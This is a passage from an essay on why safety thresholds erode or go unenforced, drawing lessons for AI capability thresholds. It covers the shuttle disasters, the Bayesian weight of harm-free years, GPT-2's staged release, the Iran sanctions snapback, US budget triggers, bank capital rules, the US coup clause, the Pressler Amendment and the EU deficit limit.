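After more damage to the sealing rings in February 1984, Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. It also cited a laboratory test in which a ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Damage that the design had ruled out was now acceptable up to a calculated maximum. In January 1985, on the coldest launch until then, gas blew past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol told NASA that the same might happen on the next flight and that the risk was acceptable.

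In April 1985, a ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the gas began to burn the backup ring too. NASA responded with a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem is serious enough to justify not flying. But the manager in charge of the boosters could waive the constraint, and did so for each later launch. The Commission found that NASA had come to expect the damage and so no longer considered it an anomaly to resolve before the next flight.

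On the evening of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the rings below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger took off the next morning in much colder weather. A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The flight records had contained a warning, but seeing it required comparing the flights with ring damage to those without. Every launch below 61°F had shown damage, compared with only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above.

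The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which players treat each survival as a reason to play again. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed that managers had knowingly gambled, arguing that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules. They examined each new kind of damage, found a technical reason to accept it, and then used it as the baseline for judging the next. She called this the normalization of deviance.

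In a later essay, *System Effects*, Vaughan applied the idea to the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 after foam damaged its wing at launch. The shuttle was still experimental, so every mission had anomalies and no single one stood out. According to Engineers Ireland, the designers had assumed that debris would never hit the heat shield. When debris did hit it and the crews came home safely, NASA recorded the missions as successes and began to treat the damage as a maintenance issue.

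Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan's explanation emphasized culture when the cause was power, because managers under pressure to launch overruled people who knew better. Good evidence supports his view of the last months before the accident. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint could cost lives, so he had not come to see the damage as normal. Vaughan's account fits the earlier years better, when engineers themselves kept finding the damage acceptable. Both problems could affect an AI threshold. A written baseline would help prevent gradual acceptance, but it would do little for an engineer whose manager can waive the rule.

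### How much a harmless year should change one's mind

A year without harm is some evidence that a capability is safe, and people who point out that AI has already passed limits set years ago are right to count it. The strength of that evidence depends on how soon a dangerous capability would probably cause visible harm.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a capability is dangerous, and that a dangerous one causes visible harm in 10 percent of years. A safe one never does. A year then passes quietly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the capability is dangerous:

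(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 0.47

After a year without harm, the probability that the danger is real falls from 50 percent to about 47 percent, because a quiet year was likely whether or not it was real. The table gives the result for longer periods and for dangers that cause harm more often or less often.

| Chance of visible harm per year, if the capability is dangerous | After 1 quiet year | After 5 | After 10 |
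|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 47% | 45% |
| 10% | 47% | 37% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% | 0.1% |

Quiet years are therefore good evidence against dangers that would show up quickly, such as a flood of automated fraud, but poor evidence against the rare catastrophes that most AI thresholds are about. Safeguards weaken the evidence further. If they stop four out of five attacks that would otherwise succeed, a 10 percent chance of harm in a year falls to 2 percent, and a quiet year hardly changes the estimate of the danger. Removing the safeguards because of that year would be a mistake.

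A year without harm can even be evidence of danger if it includes a near miss. Suppose such a year has a 20 percent chance of occurring if the capability is dangerous and a 2 percent chance if it is safe. After that year, the chance that the capability is dangerous rises from 50 percent to about 91 percent.

NASA had the same difficulty with the shuttle. Feynman found that some engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights before that was 0.99²⁴, or about 79 percent. If the managers were right, it was nearly 100 percent. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely at the start should still have given the engineers' estimate a 44 percent chance of being right just before the 25th launch.

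### When the threshold really was too low

Some thresholds are too strict from the beginning. Keeping them delays useful products, leads developers to spend money on protections nobody needs, and may make their next warning less credible.

In the example above, the chance of harm in the coming year was 5 percent at first (half of 10 percent) and 4.7 percent after the quiet year. If the harm would cost $10 billion and the safeguards would prevent half of it, the safeguards were worth up to $250 million a year at first and up to $237 million afterwards. Safeguards that cost $100 million a year were worth having in both years. If they cost $400 million, the threshold was already too strict when the company adopted it, and the company could have worked that out then.

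There is often better evidence than time passing without harm. Suppose a controlled trial finds that a model gives novices no useful help, and that this result has a 90 percent chance if the model is safe but only 20 percent if it is dangerous. The trial would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50 percent to 18 percent. It would take more than 14 years without harm to lower it as much.

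The best-known alarm of this kind in AI was about GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing. It published only a small version at first and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Its outside partners had found that readers considered the model's text fairly credible and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The model was therefore partly capable of what OpenAI had feared, even if few people seemed to be abusing it.

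Sceptics now cite GPT-2 as the model that was supposedly too dangerous to release, and as a reason to discount later warnings. The fear does look exaggerated when GPT-2 is compared with today's models. But the lack of much visible misuse over nine months could not show that withholding the full model had been unreasonable, because it was not public for most of that time. OpenAI has since reported covert influence campaigns that used its later models, so it foresaw the right kind of misuse but expected it from too early a model. Defenders of the decision cite it as a rehearsal for staged release that sacrificed little. Whichever side is right, the decision is a weak precedent for thresholds, because OpenAI had not agreed on one beforehand and chose to be careful after looking at the finished model.

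A false alarm may not make people ignore the next warning. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state, and Hurricane Fran threatened it later that year. Dillon recounts in *Close encounters* that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied the two evacuations and found no sign that the first had made people discount the second warning. This is encouraging, but Bertha did strike North Carolina, so everyone could see that the storm had been real. When an AI company holds back a model and nothing happens, people have no similar evidence that the danger was real.

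### After a disaster

If harm does come, the same habits of judgement make inaction look negligent. In the mock-jury experiment, people who judged the city after a flood were more than twice as likely to say that it should have paid for a precaution as those who judged beforehand. Baron and Hershey found something similar in a medical case where doing nothing was the right decision. A woman had a 5 percent chance of cancer, and her doctor did not order the only available test, which was too inaccurate to justify treatment whatever its result. On the scale from −30 to 30, students gave the doctor −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. The gap almost vanished when they repeated the case in a later experiment, so this result is shaky, although the overall bias appeared in both experiments.

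A developer that relaxes a threshold after several quiet years should therefore expect little sympathy if an attack follows, even if it had good reasons. Baron and Hershey suggest that when a decision turns out badly, reviewers take the viewpoint of the people who made it and use only what they knew. Decisions that turn out well need the same review but seldom get it. No presidential commission investigated NASA's 24 safe flights, although the evidence about cold weather and damaged rings was already in the agency's files.

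## Triggers that take effect unless someone stops them

Once a threshold has been crossed, doing nothing is the easy choice, because it needs no vote and looks wise if a year passes without incident. Some rules instead make the agreed response take effect on a fixed date unless somebody stops it, so people who would rather do nothing have to win a vote. The best-known rule of this kind is the snapback in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which brought back United Nations sanctions in September 2025. US budget law has used the same idea since 1985, and US banking law since 1991.

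### How the snapback works

Under the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions it had imposed between 2006 and 2010. A Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Russia or China could therefore veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal.

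The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) avoided this by changing what the Council would vote on. A country in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council doesn't adopt it, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

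Russia can't use its veto to prevent the sanctions from returning, because the only resolution it could block is the one that would keep them lifted. After a complaint, Britain, France or the United States can restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, even if the other 14 members all vote for it. The country that complained can also stop the countdown by telling the Council that the problem has been resolved.

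The deal added an earlier stage for settling disputes. A joint commission of the participants would have 15 days to resolve a complaint, and foreign ministers could take another 15. A three-member advisory board could give an opinion, which the commission would have up to five days to consider. Renewed sanctions should take effect about 65 days after a complaint, unless the participants all agreed to extend the talks.

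Two other terms affected how governments used the snapback. The resolution recorded Iran's statement that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. The resolution would also expire on October 18, 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and the snapback would expire with it unless someone had used it first.

### Six years before the clock started

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. A year later, Iran announced it would stop meeting some of its commitments. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported breaches from July 2019 onward. That November they found 372.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than the deal allowed, and enrichment of 4.5 percent, above the limit of 3.67 percent. These figures come from Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward's *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025),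 the notice with which Germany, France and Britain eventually started the countdown.

In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, much closer to the roughly 90 percent typical of weapons than to the level power stations use. By May 2025 its stockpile was more than 20 times as large as in November 2019 and included 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. The three governments counted the 60 percent material as more than nine "significant quantities", the IAEA's unit for an amount that might be enough to make a bomb.

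The United States tried to use the snapback much earlier, in August 2020. *Nations Rebuff U.S. on Iran* (Davenport, 2020) reports that the United States first proposed an ordinary resolution to extend an arms embargo on Iran and won only one other vote, from the Dominican Republic. Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of Iran's breaches. France, Germany and Britain replied that the United States had "ceased to be a JCPOA participant in 2018" and so had no right to complain. The United States argued, in a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (2020), that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that leaving the deal could not change the resolution.

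Thirteen of the other 14 members wrote to oppose the American move, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Indonesia's ambassador, presiding, said he could take no further action without a consensus. The United States declared the sanctions restored a month later, but hardly any other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The argument was about who could report Iran's breaches, which were well documented. The resolution had removed the need for a majority to punish Iran, but members still had to agree that a valid complaint existed.

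France, Germany and Britain had an undisputed right to complain but waited until August 2025 to use it. They had begun the deal's dispute process in January 2020, but the participants agreed they needed more time, and a procedure meant to last about a month stayed open for more than five years. Negotiations in 2021 and 2022 produced two proposed settlements, and the three governments say Iran rejected both.

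The three governments had good reasons to hesitate. The United States had left first, so punishing Iran could look unfair, and Iran would probably respond to renewed sanctions by abandoning what remained of the deal. The snapback also allowed no smaller penalty than bringing back six resolutions at once, whether Iran had slightly exceeded its stockpile limit or accumulated near-weapons-grade uranium. Early breaches seemed too minor for such a response, and as the breaches grew, the governments could tell themselves they would still have the option next year.

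In July 2025, Britain, France and Germany offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed negotiations, met its obligations to the inspectors and addressed concerns about its highly enriched uranium, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025). Iran did not do enough to satisfy them. Sanctions would return 30 days after notice was given, so the three had to give notice by mid-September for that to happen before the resolution expired. They did so on August 28, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the timing deliberate, partly because of the coming expiry. Russia was also due to take over the Council's presidency in October, and the events of 2020 had shown how much could depend on the president.

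### What happened when the sanctions returned

On September 19, 2025, the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members were in favour, nine were against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. If the nine members who opposed it had instead been voting for an ordinary resolution to impose sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. The reversed default therefore probably decided the result.

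China and Russia had also proposed extending the deal by six months, to April 18, 2026, but that failed on September 26, again by nine votes to four (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned as scheduled, 20 days before the snapback would have expired. Iran Watch (2025), which tracks Iran's weapons programmes, reported that on September 28 the UN reissued its list of people and companies whose assets countries must freeze, and the European Union issued matching rules.

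Iran, Russia and China do not recognise the result, saying that Resolution 2231 expired on October 18, 2025, and that the sanctions ended for good. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) argued that the European notice had violated the deal's dispute procedure, and Russia said the three European governments were themselves "chronic violators" of the deal. Britain answered that the resolution requires only that a participant notify the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance. The resolution's text supports Britain, and all three European governments, unlike the United States in 2020, had stayed in the deal. The objection about procedure is harder to dismiss, because the deal expected a complaining country to describe its efforts to exhaust the dispute process, and the process begun in 2020 had long been without deadlines.

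Most of the Council accepts that the sanctions are back. In March, June and July 2026, Russia and China tried to keep meetings about them off the agenda and lost each time by 11 votes to two, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). They could not veto the meetings because the Council does not allow vetoes on procedural questions. But enforcing the sanctions also requires a committee of Council members to oversee them and a panel of independent experts to investigate violations, and the Council could not agree on the committee's chair or on the experts.

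In March 2026 the United States, which was presiding over the Council, took over the chair's duties. By August the dispute had kept the Council from choosing committee leaders for eight months, a record according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). The expert panel never started work, because its members needed everyone's approval. On September 17, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although eleven members had voted for it, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026).

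*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) reports that two weeks later, Britain repeated that the sanctions bind every UN member, while admitting that the panel's end would make the Council's work harder. The United States began seeking a new multilateral body to do the monitoring (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). VOA reported that the United States has also accused Russia of violating the restored resolutions by buying missiles from Iran and supplying it with attack helicopters. The reversed default applied only to the decision to restore sanctions, so Russia and China could still use their vetoes against the continuing work of enforcing them.

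The return of sanctions has not brought the nuclear programme back under control either. Inspectors had already lost access to the most sensitive sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. Inspections stopped almost everywhere after a second round of strikes began in February 2026, and by June the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The wars make it impossible to tell what the sanctions would have achieved alone. In September 2026 the IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026).

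### Automatic cuts to the US budget

US budget triggers take effect without a government having to complain first. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a limit on the federal deficit that fell from $171.9 billion in fiscal year 1986 to zero in 1991. From 1987, if forecasts put the deficit more than $10 billion over the limit, the president had to order spending cuts, known as sequestration, to make up the difference. Half the cuts would come from defence and half from other programmes, with exceptions such as Social Security.

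The law first gave the final calculation to the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office. In July 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an officer whom Congress could remove could not tell the president what to cut. The law's fallback for such a ruling required Congress to vote for the cuts, so for a time they no longer took effect automatically.

Congress repaired the trigger in 1987 by giving the calculation to the White House budget office. It also raised the 1988 deficit limit from $108 billion to $144 billion and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. Because the test used a forecast made around the start of the year, Congress and the White House could meet the limits by making optimistic assumptions or moving payments between years. In 1989, they brought a military payday forward from October 1 to late September, which moved the cost into the previous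 fiscal year. The actual deficit in 1990 was $221 billion, more than twice the revised limit of $100 billion.

That autumn the law called for about $85 billion in cuts. Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the fixed deficit limits with caps on annual spending and a requirement to offset the cost of new benefits or tax cuts. They changed the rules just as the cuts were due, but the case for doing so was reasonable. A recession had begun and the government was paying for the collapse of hundreds of savings banks, which raised the deficit whatever Congress did. The new rules applied to decisions that Congress controlled.

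Congress returned to automatic cuts in the Budget Control Act of 2011. A 12-member committee, half from each party, was to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If it failed, cuts would start in January 2013, again split between defence and domestic spending so that both parties would dislike them. The lawmakers who wrote it expected the threat to produce a deal, but it didn't. Congress postponed the cuts by two months and reduced them, then let $85 billion in cuts begin on March 1, 2013.

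The trigger had therefore worked, in that the government carried out a response almost nobody wanted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the same audit office under a newer name, found that agencies put more than 770,000 employees on unpaid leave for one to seven days. When leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights that April, Congress let the aviation agency pay them from other funds in less than a week, but programmes with less influential users got no such help.

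Congress made a broader retreat in December 2013, less than ten months after the cuts began, when it raised the spending caps for the next two years by a total of $63 billion. It raised them again for each later pair of years, by about $80 billion in 2015, almost $300 billion in 2018 and about $320 billion in 2019. From 2018 the caps were higher than they would have been under the 2011 law without any automatic cuts. To offset part of the cost, Congress made some of the automatic cuts to benefit programmes last for more years, which had no immediate effect on anyone.

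### Acting on weak banks before they fail

Prompt corrective action is a US rule that ties what regulators must do about a weak bank to how much capital it has left. Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. During the 1980s, regulators often let insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many made riskier loans and lost more, at great cost to taxpayers. Congress responded in 1991 with a law requiring regulators to take stronger steps as a bank's capital falls. These requirements took effect in December 1992.

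| Level | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to under 5% | Limits on deposits gathered through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 3% to under 4% | A plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days; limits on growth and payouts |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced share sale, a merger or new managers |
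| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Closure or government control within 90 days, unless regulators document a better alternative |

These are simplified versions of the current levels. A bank must also meet ratios that give riskier assets more weight, and its worst result determines its level. Banks report their capital every quarter, so the first steps apply without a regulator having to persuade anyone that a bank looks weak.

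The 2008 financial crisis was the system's hardest test. In a 2011 review, the inspectors general who oversee the federal bank regulators found that regulators had generally applied the steps properly and had closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly. But GAO, which also reviewed the system that year, found that every bank that failed after going through the process because of low capital had cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

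Reported capital falls too late to prevent losses to the deposit insurer. Suppose a bank reports $1 billion in assets and owes $980 million, which leaves capital of 2 percent. If regulators close it then, the insurer should lose nothing. But if buyers will pay only 90 cents on the dollar for the assets, the sale raises $900 million, which is $80 million less than the bank owes. The bank was insolvent before its reported capital fell to the last trigger level. GAO found that poor earnings, bad loans and heavy exposure to a single sector were earlier warning signs, and it recommended that regulators consider adding a trigger based on such signs.

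GAO's comparison does not prove that the rule achieved nothing. The two groups of banks may have failed for different reasons, and regulators told GAO that the process encouraged other banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But a rule based on reported capital can also miss a failure completely, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank, which counted as well capitalised until it collapsed in March 2023. The bank had more than $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds, which the rules allowed it to leave out of its reported capital, and depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. An AI threshold that depends on a test score could fail in the same way, triggering the promised response only after the danger had arrived.

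### Who can start the clock, and who can rewrite the rule

The Iran snapback was the only one of these triggers that required a government to make an accusation, and the only one that went unused for six years after a documented breach. Its expiry date helped prompt the three European governments to act, because they faced losing the option altogether. If they had waited another three weeks, their notice would have come too late.

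The snapback was much harder to rewrite than the American laws. Any change to Resolution 2231 needed the consent of every permanent member, including the likely accusers, so Russia and China could not soften it on their own. Congress could change the budget cuts with another ordinary law, and repeatedly did once the cuts began to hurt. The bank rules also rest on ordinary law but have lasted more than 30 years. One likely reason is that closing a bank hurts relatively few people at a time, while other banks, which pay for deposit insurance, benefit when regulators act early.

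An AI company that writes its own thresholds is more like Congress than the Security Council. If its board can amend the policy alone, a response that takes effect by default will last only as long as the board is willing to accept the consequences.

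## Triggers that wait for someone to declare a breach

Many rules set a penalty for a breach but let someone choose whether to declare that a breach has occurred. Under the snapback, three governments could have complained at any time but waited six years. Those who must declare a breach are more tempted to stay quiet when the penalty would hurt them, as when an AI company judges whether it has crossed a threshold. Two American foreign-aid laws and the European Union's limit on budget deficits show how officials behave in that position.

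### The coup clause and Egypt

Since the 1980s, US law has restricted aid to governments that take power in a coup. The current clause, Section 7008 of the yearly foreign-aid budget, applies when the military overthrows a "duly elected head of government" or plays a decisive role in the overthrow. Aid may resume once the secretary of state certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office. The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) points out that the clause sets no deadline or format for finding that a coup has happened. In practice the State Department decides whether one has, and it answers to the president, whose foreign policy a cut-off would disrupt.

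On July 3, 2013, Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi, who had won an election the year before. It suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. The army's supporters called this a popular revolution because it followed huge protests, but nobody doubted that the army had removed Morsi.

The United States was giving Egypt about $1.5 billion a year, mostly for its military. Declaring that a coup had occurred would have stopped much of this money and angered an army that kept the peace with Israel and controlled the Suez Canal. The clause also had no waiver at the time, so the administration could not have declared a coup and then exempted the aid it most wanted to keep.

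Three weeks later, officials told members of Congress that they would not decide whether Morsi's removal was a coup. The administration accepted that it had to cut off aid if it was one, but the State Department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, argued that the law did not require a formal finding and that making one was not in the national interest. "We have determined we are not going to make a determination," she said, as quoted in Reason's *Obama Administration Won't Call Morsi's Removal a 'Coup'*. The legal commentator Benjamin Wittes mocked this position in *If You Think You Had a Bad Day on Friday* (2013).

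The legal argument was weak. When officials again avoided the word "coup" after soldiers seized power in Niger in 2023, Lawfare, a website on national security law, noted that the restriction depends on what happened, not on whether officials use the label. On that reading, the restriction should have applied to Egypt from the day Morsi fell. Only Congress was in a good position to insist on this, and it made an exception instead. From fiscal year 2014, it provided money for Egypt, with conditions, "notwithstanding" other laws.

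The administration still penalized Egypt in October 2013 by withholding some aircraft, tanks and missiles, along with part of the cash. It released the weapons in March 2015. Because it had avoided a formal finding, it could decide how large the penalty would be and when it would end.

In *Egypt, Obama, Coups, and Law*, a critic at the Council on Foreign Relations thought the administration should have obeyed the clause and asked Congress for a waiver. The administration had followed the law in Mali, even though Mali's new government needed help against al Qaeda. Asking Congress would have been more honest, but the administration would have had to admit publicly that there had been a coup, and Congress might still have refused the waiver.

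Officials have also avoided applying the clause in other ways. After soldiers forced the president of Honduras into exile in 2009, the State Department called the event a coup d'état but not a "military coup", because the legislature and courts had endorsed it. After a coup in Niger in 2010, the department suggested that the president had lost his elected status by extending his own term. The United States still suspended aid in both cases, but because it had not invoked the clause, it could restart programmes when it liked.

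Congress responded by removing the word "military" from the clause's title and, for fiscal year 2023, adding a waiver that lets the secretary of state exempt individual programmes on national security grounds. Later in 2023 the State Department applied the clause to Niger, where the United States had spent more than $100 million on a base, and to Gabon. It first used the waiver in 2024, to give Gabon maritime security aid. Two cases are too few to show that the waiver made officials more willing to declare a coup, and the department still took more than two months to declare the one in Niger. But the waiver does give officials less reason to avoid a declaration, because they can now make one without losing every programme.

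### Certifying that Pakistan had no bomb

Under the coup clause, aid continues if officials stay silent. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 reversed this default for Pakistan. Aid and arms sales would stop unless the president certified in writing each year that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American help would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. These conditions are still in Title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign Relations and Intercourse*), though Congress has since narrowed them.

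The weakness was the word "possess". Senator John Glenn and others had wanted the president to certify that Pakistan was not developing a weapon either, but the White House and its supporters in Congress won the narrower wording, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. A country can have the design, uranium and parts for a bomb without having assembled one, so on a strict reading the president could truthfully certify that Pakistan did not possess a weapon until very late in its development.

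American officials knew a great deal about the programme. In 1981, State Department analysts judged that Pakistan could probably build a workable device but was unlikely to have enough nuclear material for a test before 1983. Its ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, later promised President Reagan not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. In August 1987 a senior American diplomat, Michael Armacost, told Zia that the United States had information about enrichment above 90 percent, which is suitable for weapons. Zia laughed this off and said the Americans would have to accept his word. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) includes records of the exchange.

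Refusing to certify would have risked disrupting American aid to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army, which went through Pakistan. Congress was also considering a six-year, $4 billion aid programme for Pakistan, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Clear Path for Aid to Pakistan* reported that November. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the government's arms control agency, asked Reagan to delay the certification to keep up the pressure on Zia. Reagan signed it on December 17, 1987. That day, a jury in Philadelphia convicted Arshad Pervez, a buyer linked to Pakistan's nuclear network, over an attempt to obtain special steel and beryllium.

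The conviction made a second law applicable, the Solarz Amendment, which required the United States to cut off aid to a country whose agents illegally bought American goods for a nuclear weapon. In January 1988 Reagan invoked that law and waived the penalty at the same time. Congressman James Leach had argued the previous summer that the amendment put the administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was almost inevitable, and had suggested a partial cut instead. The White House might have been willing to impose a smaller penalty.

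President George H. W. Bush made the same certification on October 5, 1989, in a *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* that repeats the two statutory conditions almost word for word. A year later he declined to sign. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Nuclear Concerns Endanger Pakistan Aid* put the aid at stake at about $500 million and mentioned reports that the administration was seeking permission to continue it for six months. No extension came, and the Congressional Research Service (2001) dates the suspension of aid and arms sales to October 1990. The United States could no longer deliver the 28 F-16 fighter aircraft Pakistan had ordered, as Senator Larry Pressler complained in the Congressional Record (1995).

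Two developments may explain why the answer changed in 1990. The Soviet army had left Afghanistan in February 1989, so the United States needed Pakistan less. The evidence had probably changed too, with reports that Pakistan had begun making weapon cores. Both changes came within about 20 months, so the timing alone doesn't show which mattered more. Glenn was sure that the earlier certificates were a sham. In a Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record (1995), he complained that Reagan and Bush had interpreted "possess" in a way that would make a cynical lawyer blush.

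Reagan argued that aid gave the United States more influence over Pakistan than sanctions would. There is little evidence for this, since Pakistan enriched uranium throughout the years of aid. Glenn credited cutting off aid with the first signs of restraint, a freeze on making highly enriched uranium, but Pakistan still tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Congress loosened the amendment after it took effect. In 1996 it limited the ban to military aid and equipment, with exceptions such as counterterrorism and peacekeeping. By the end of 1999 it had allowed the president to waive the ban with no time limit, according to the Congressional Research Service (1999). President George W. Bush used that power in September 2001, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

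### Europe's 3 percent limit

European Union members promise to keep their budget deficits at or below 3 percent of national income. The Stability and Growth Pact, agreed in 1997, set out a series of steps against countries that exceed the limit, which can end in a fine for those that use the euro. The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines the figures and recommends each step. The finance ministers in the Council then decide by voting on one another's budgets, knowing that their own may be next.

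Germany and France exceeded the deficit limit in 2002, and the early steps went as planned. The Commission reported on Germany that November and on France the following April, according to *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*. Within weeks of each report it formally recorded an excessive deficit, and the Council agreed. By the autumn of 2003 the Commission thought neither country had done enough, and it asked the Council to give both countries formal notice, the last stage before sanctions.

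On November 25, the ministers fell short of the majority required to give notice. They instead suspended the procedure and welcomed both countries' promises to get their deficits below 3 percent in 2005, according to Mondaq's *ECJ Overturns Council Suspension of Deficit Proceedings Against Germany and France*. Voting for notice would have meant confronting the two largest economies in the euro area while both were struggling to grow. The European Central Bank warned the same day, in its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions*, that the decision carried "serious dangers".

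According to a cable published as Scoop's *Cablegate*, an official at the Council interpreted the suspension more kindly, telling American diplomats that it was meant to keep the threat of sanctions alive, because the ministers had said they would act if either country broke its new promise. They eventually did after Germany missed the 2005 target. In March 2006 the Council gave Germany notice, with a new deadline of 2007. Growth then brought the deficit down before anyone had to discuss a fine.

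The Commission had meanwhile taken the Council to court. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension, along with the changes that ministers had made to their earlier recommendations. But it refused to consider the Council's failure to give notice, because without a majority the Council had taken no decision that could be annulled (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). Ministers could not rewrite the procedure, but they could stall it by not voting for the next step. According to King's *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* (2004), the ruling appeared to leave them free to ignore the Commission's recommendations. The economist Daniel Gros told VOA that the Council still had "the last word" on fines.

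In 2005, governments kept the 3 percent deficit limit but made breaches easier to excuse. Before the reform, a country could generally cite a severe downturn as an excuse only if its economy had shrunk by at least 2 percent in a year, or by somewhat less in special circumstances. Afterwards, any year of negative growth could count, as could a long period of very slow growth. The Commission also had to weigh other factors, such as public investment and pension reform, and countries could get more time to correct their deficits. There was a real case for the change, since many economists had criticised the original pact for forcing cuts during recessions, but governments that had just broken the old rules had requested it.

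The debt crisis that began in Greece in 2009 led governments to make fines harder to block. Since December 2011, a fine proposed by the Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. That majority currently requires 55 percent of the voting countries, with 65 percent of their combined population. If countries with half the population oppose a fine, it still takes effect because they fall short of 65 percent. The same fine would fail if the Council had to approve it, because its supporters would also fall short.

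The cases of Spain and Portugal tested the new rule in 2016. Spain's 2015 deficit was about 5 percent, above its target of 4.2 percent, and Portugal's was 4.4 percent in the year it was supposed to fall below 3 percent. On July 12, 2016, the Council found that neither country had taken effective action. The Commission then had 20 days to recommend a fine of up to 0.2 percent of national income, which would have been about €2 billion for Spain and more than €300 million for Portugal. It recommended a fine of zero, and the ministers accepted this in August.

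The Commission cited the two countries' reforms and the difficult economic conditions. Fines would also have added to the deficits they were meant to punish, and they would have come weeks after Britain voted to leave the EU, when the Commission was reluctant to become unpopular in two more countries. That spring, its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said it was patient over the French deficit "because it is France". The voting rule had made it harder for ministers to stop a fine, but the Commission still had to propose one first.

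The EU can fine a government when less is at stake. In 2015 the Council fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending. The fine was roughly a hundredth of the penalty Spain avoided a year later, and it punished false statistics, which few politicians wanted to defend.

The Commission and the Council suspended much of the enforcement from 2020 to 2023 through an escape clause for severe downturns. New rules in 2024 kept the 3 percent limit and cut the initial fine to a maximum of 0.05 percent of national income, payable every six months until the country acts. The smaller amount was supposed to make fines easier to impose. In 2025 another escape clause gave countries room for extra defence spending. By the end of that year nine countries, including France and Italy, were in the deficit procedure, and the EU had still never fined a country for an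 excessive deficit.

### The red line in Syria

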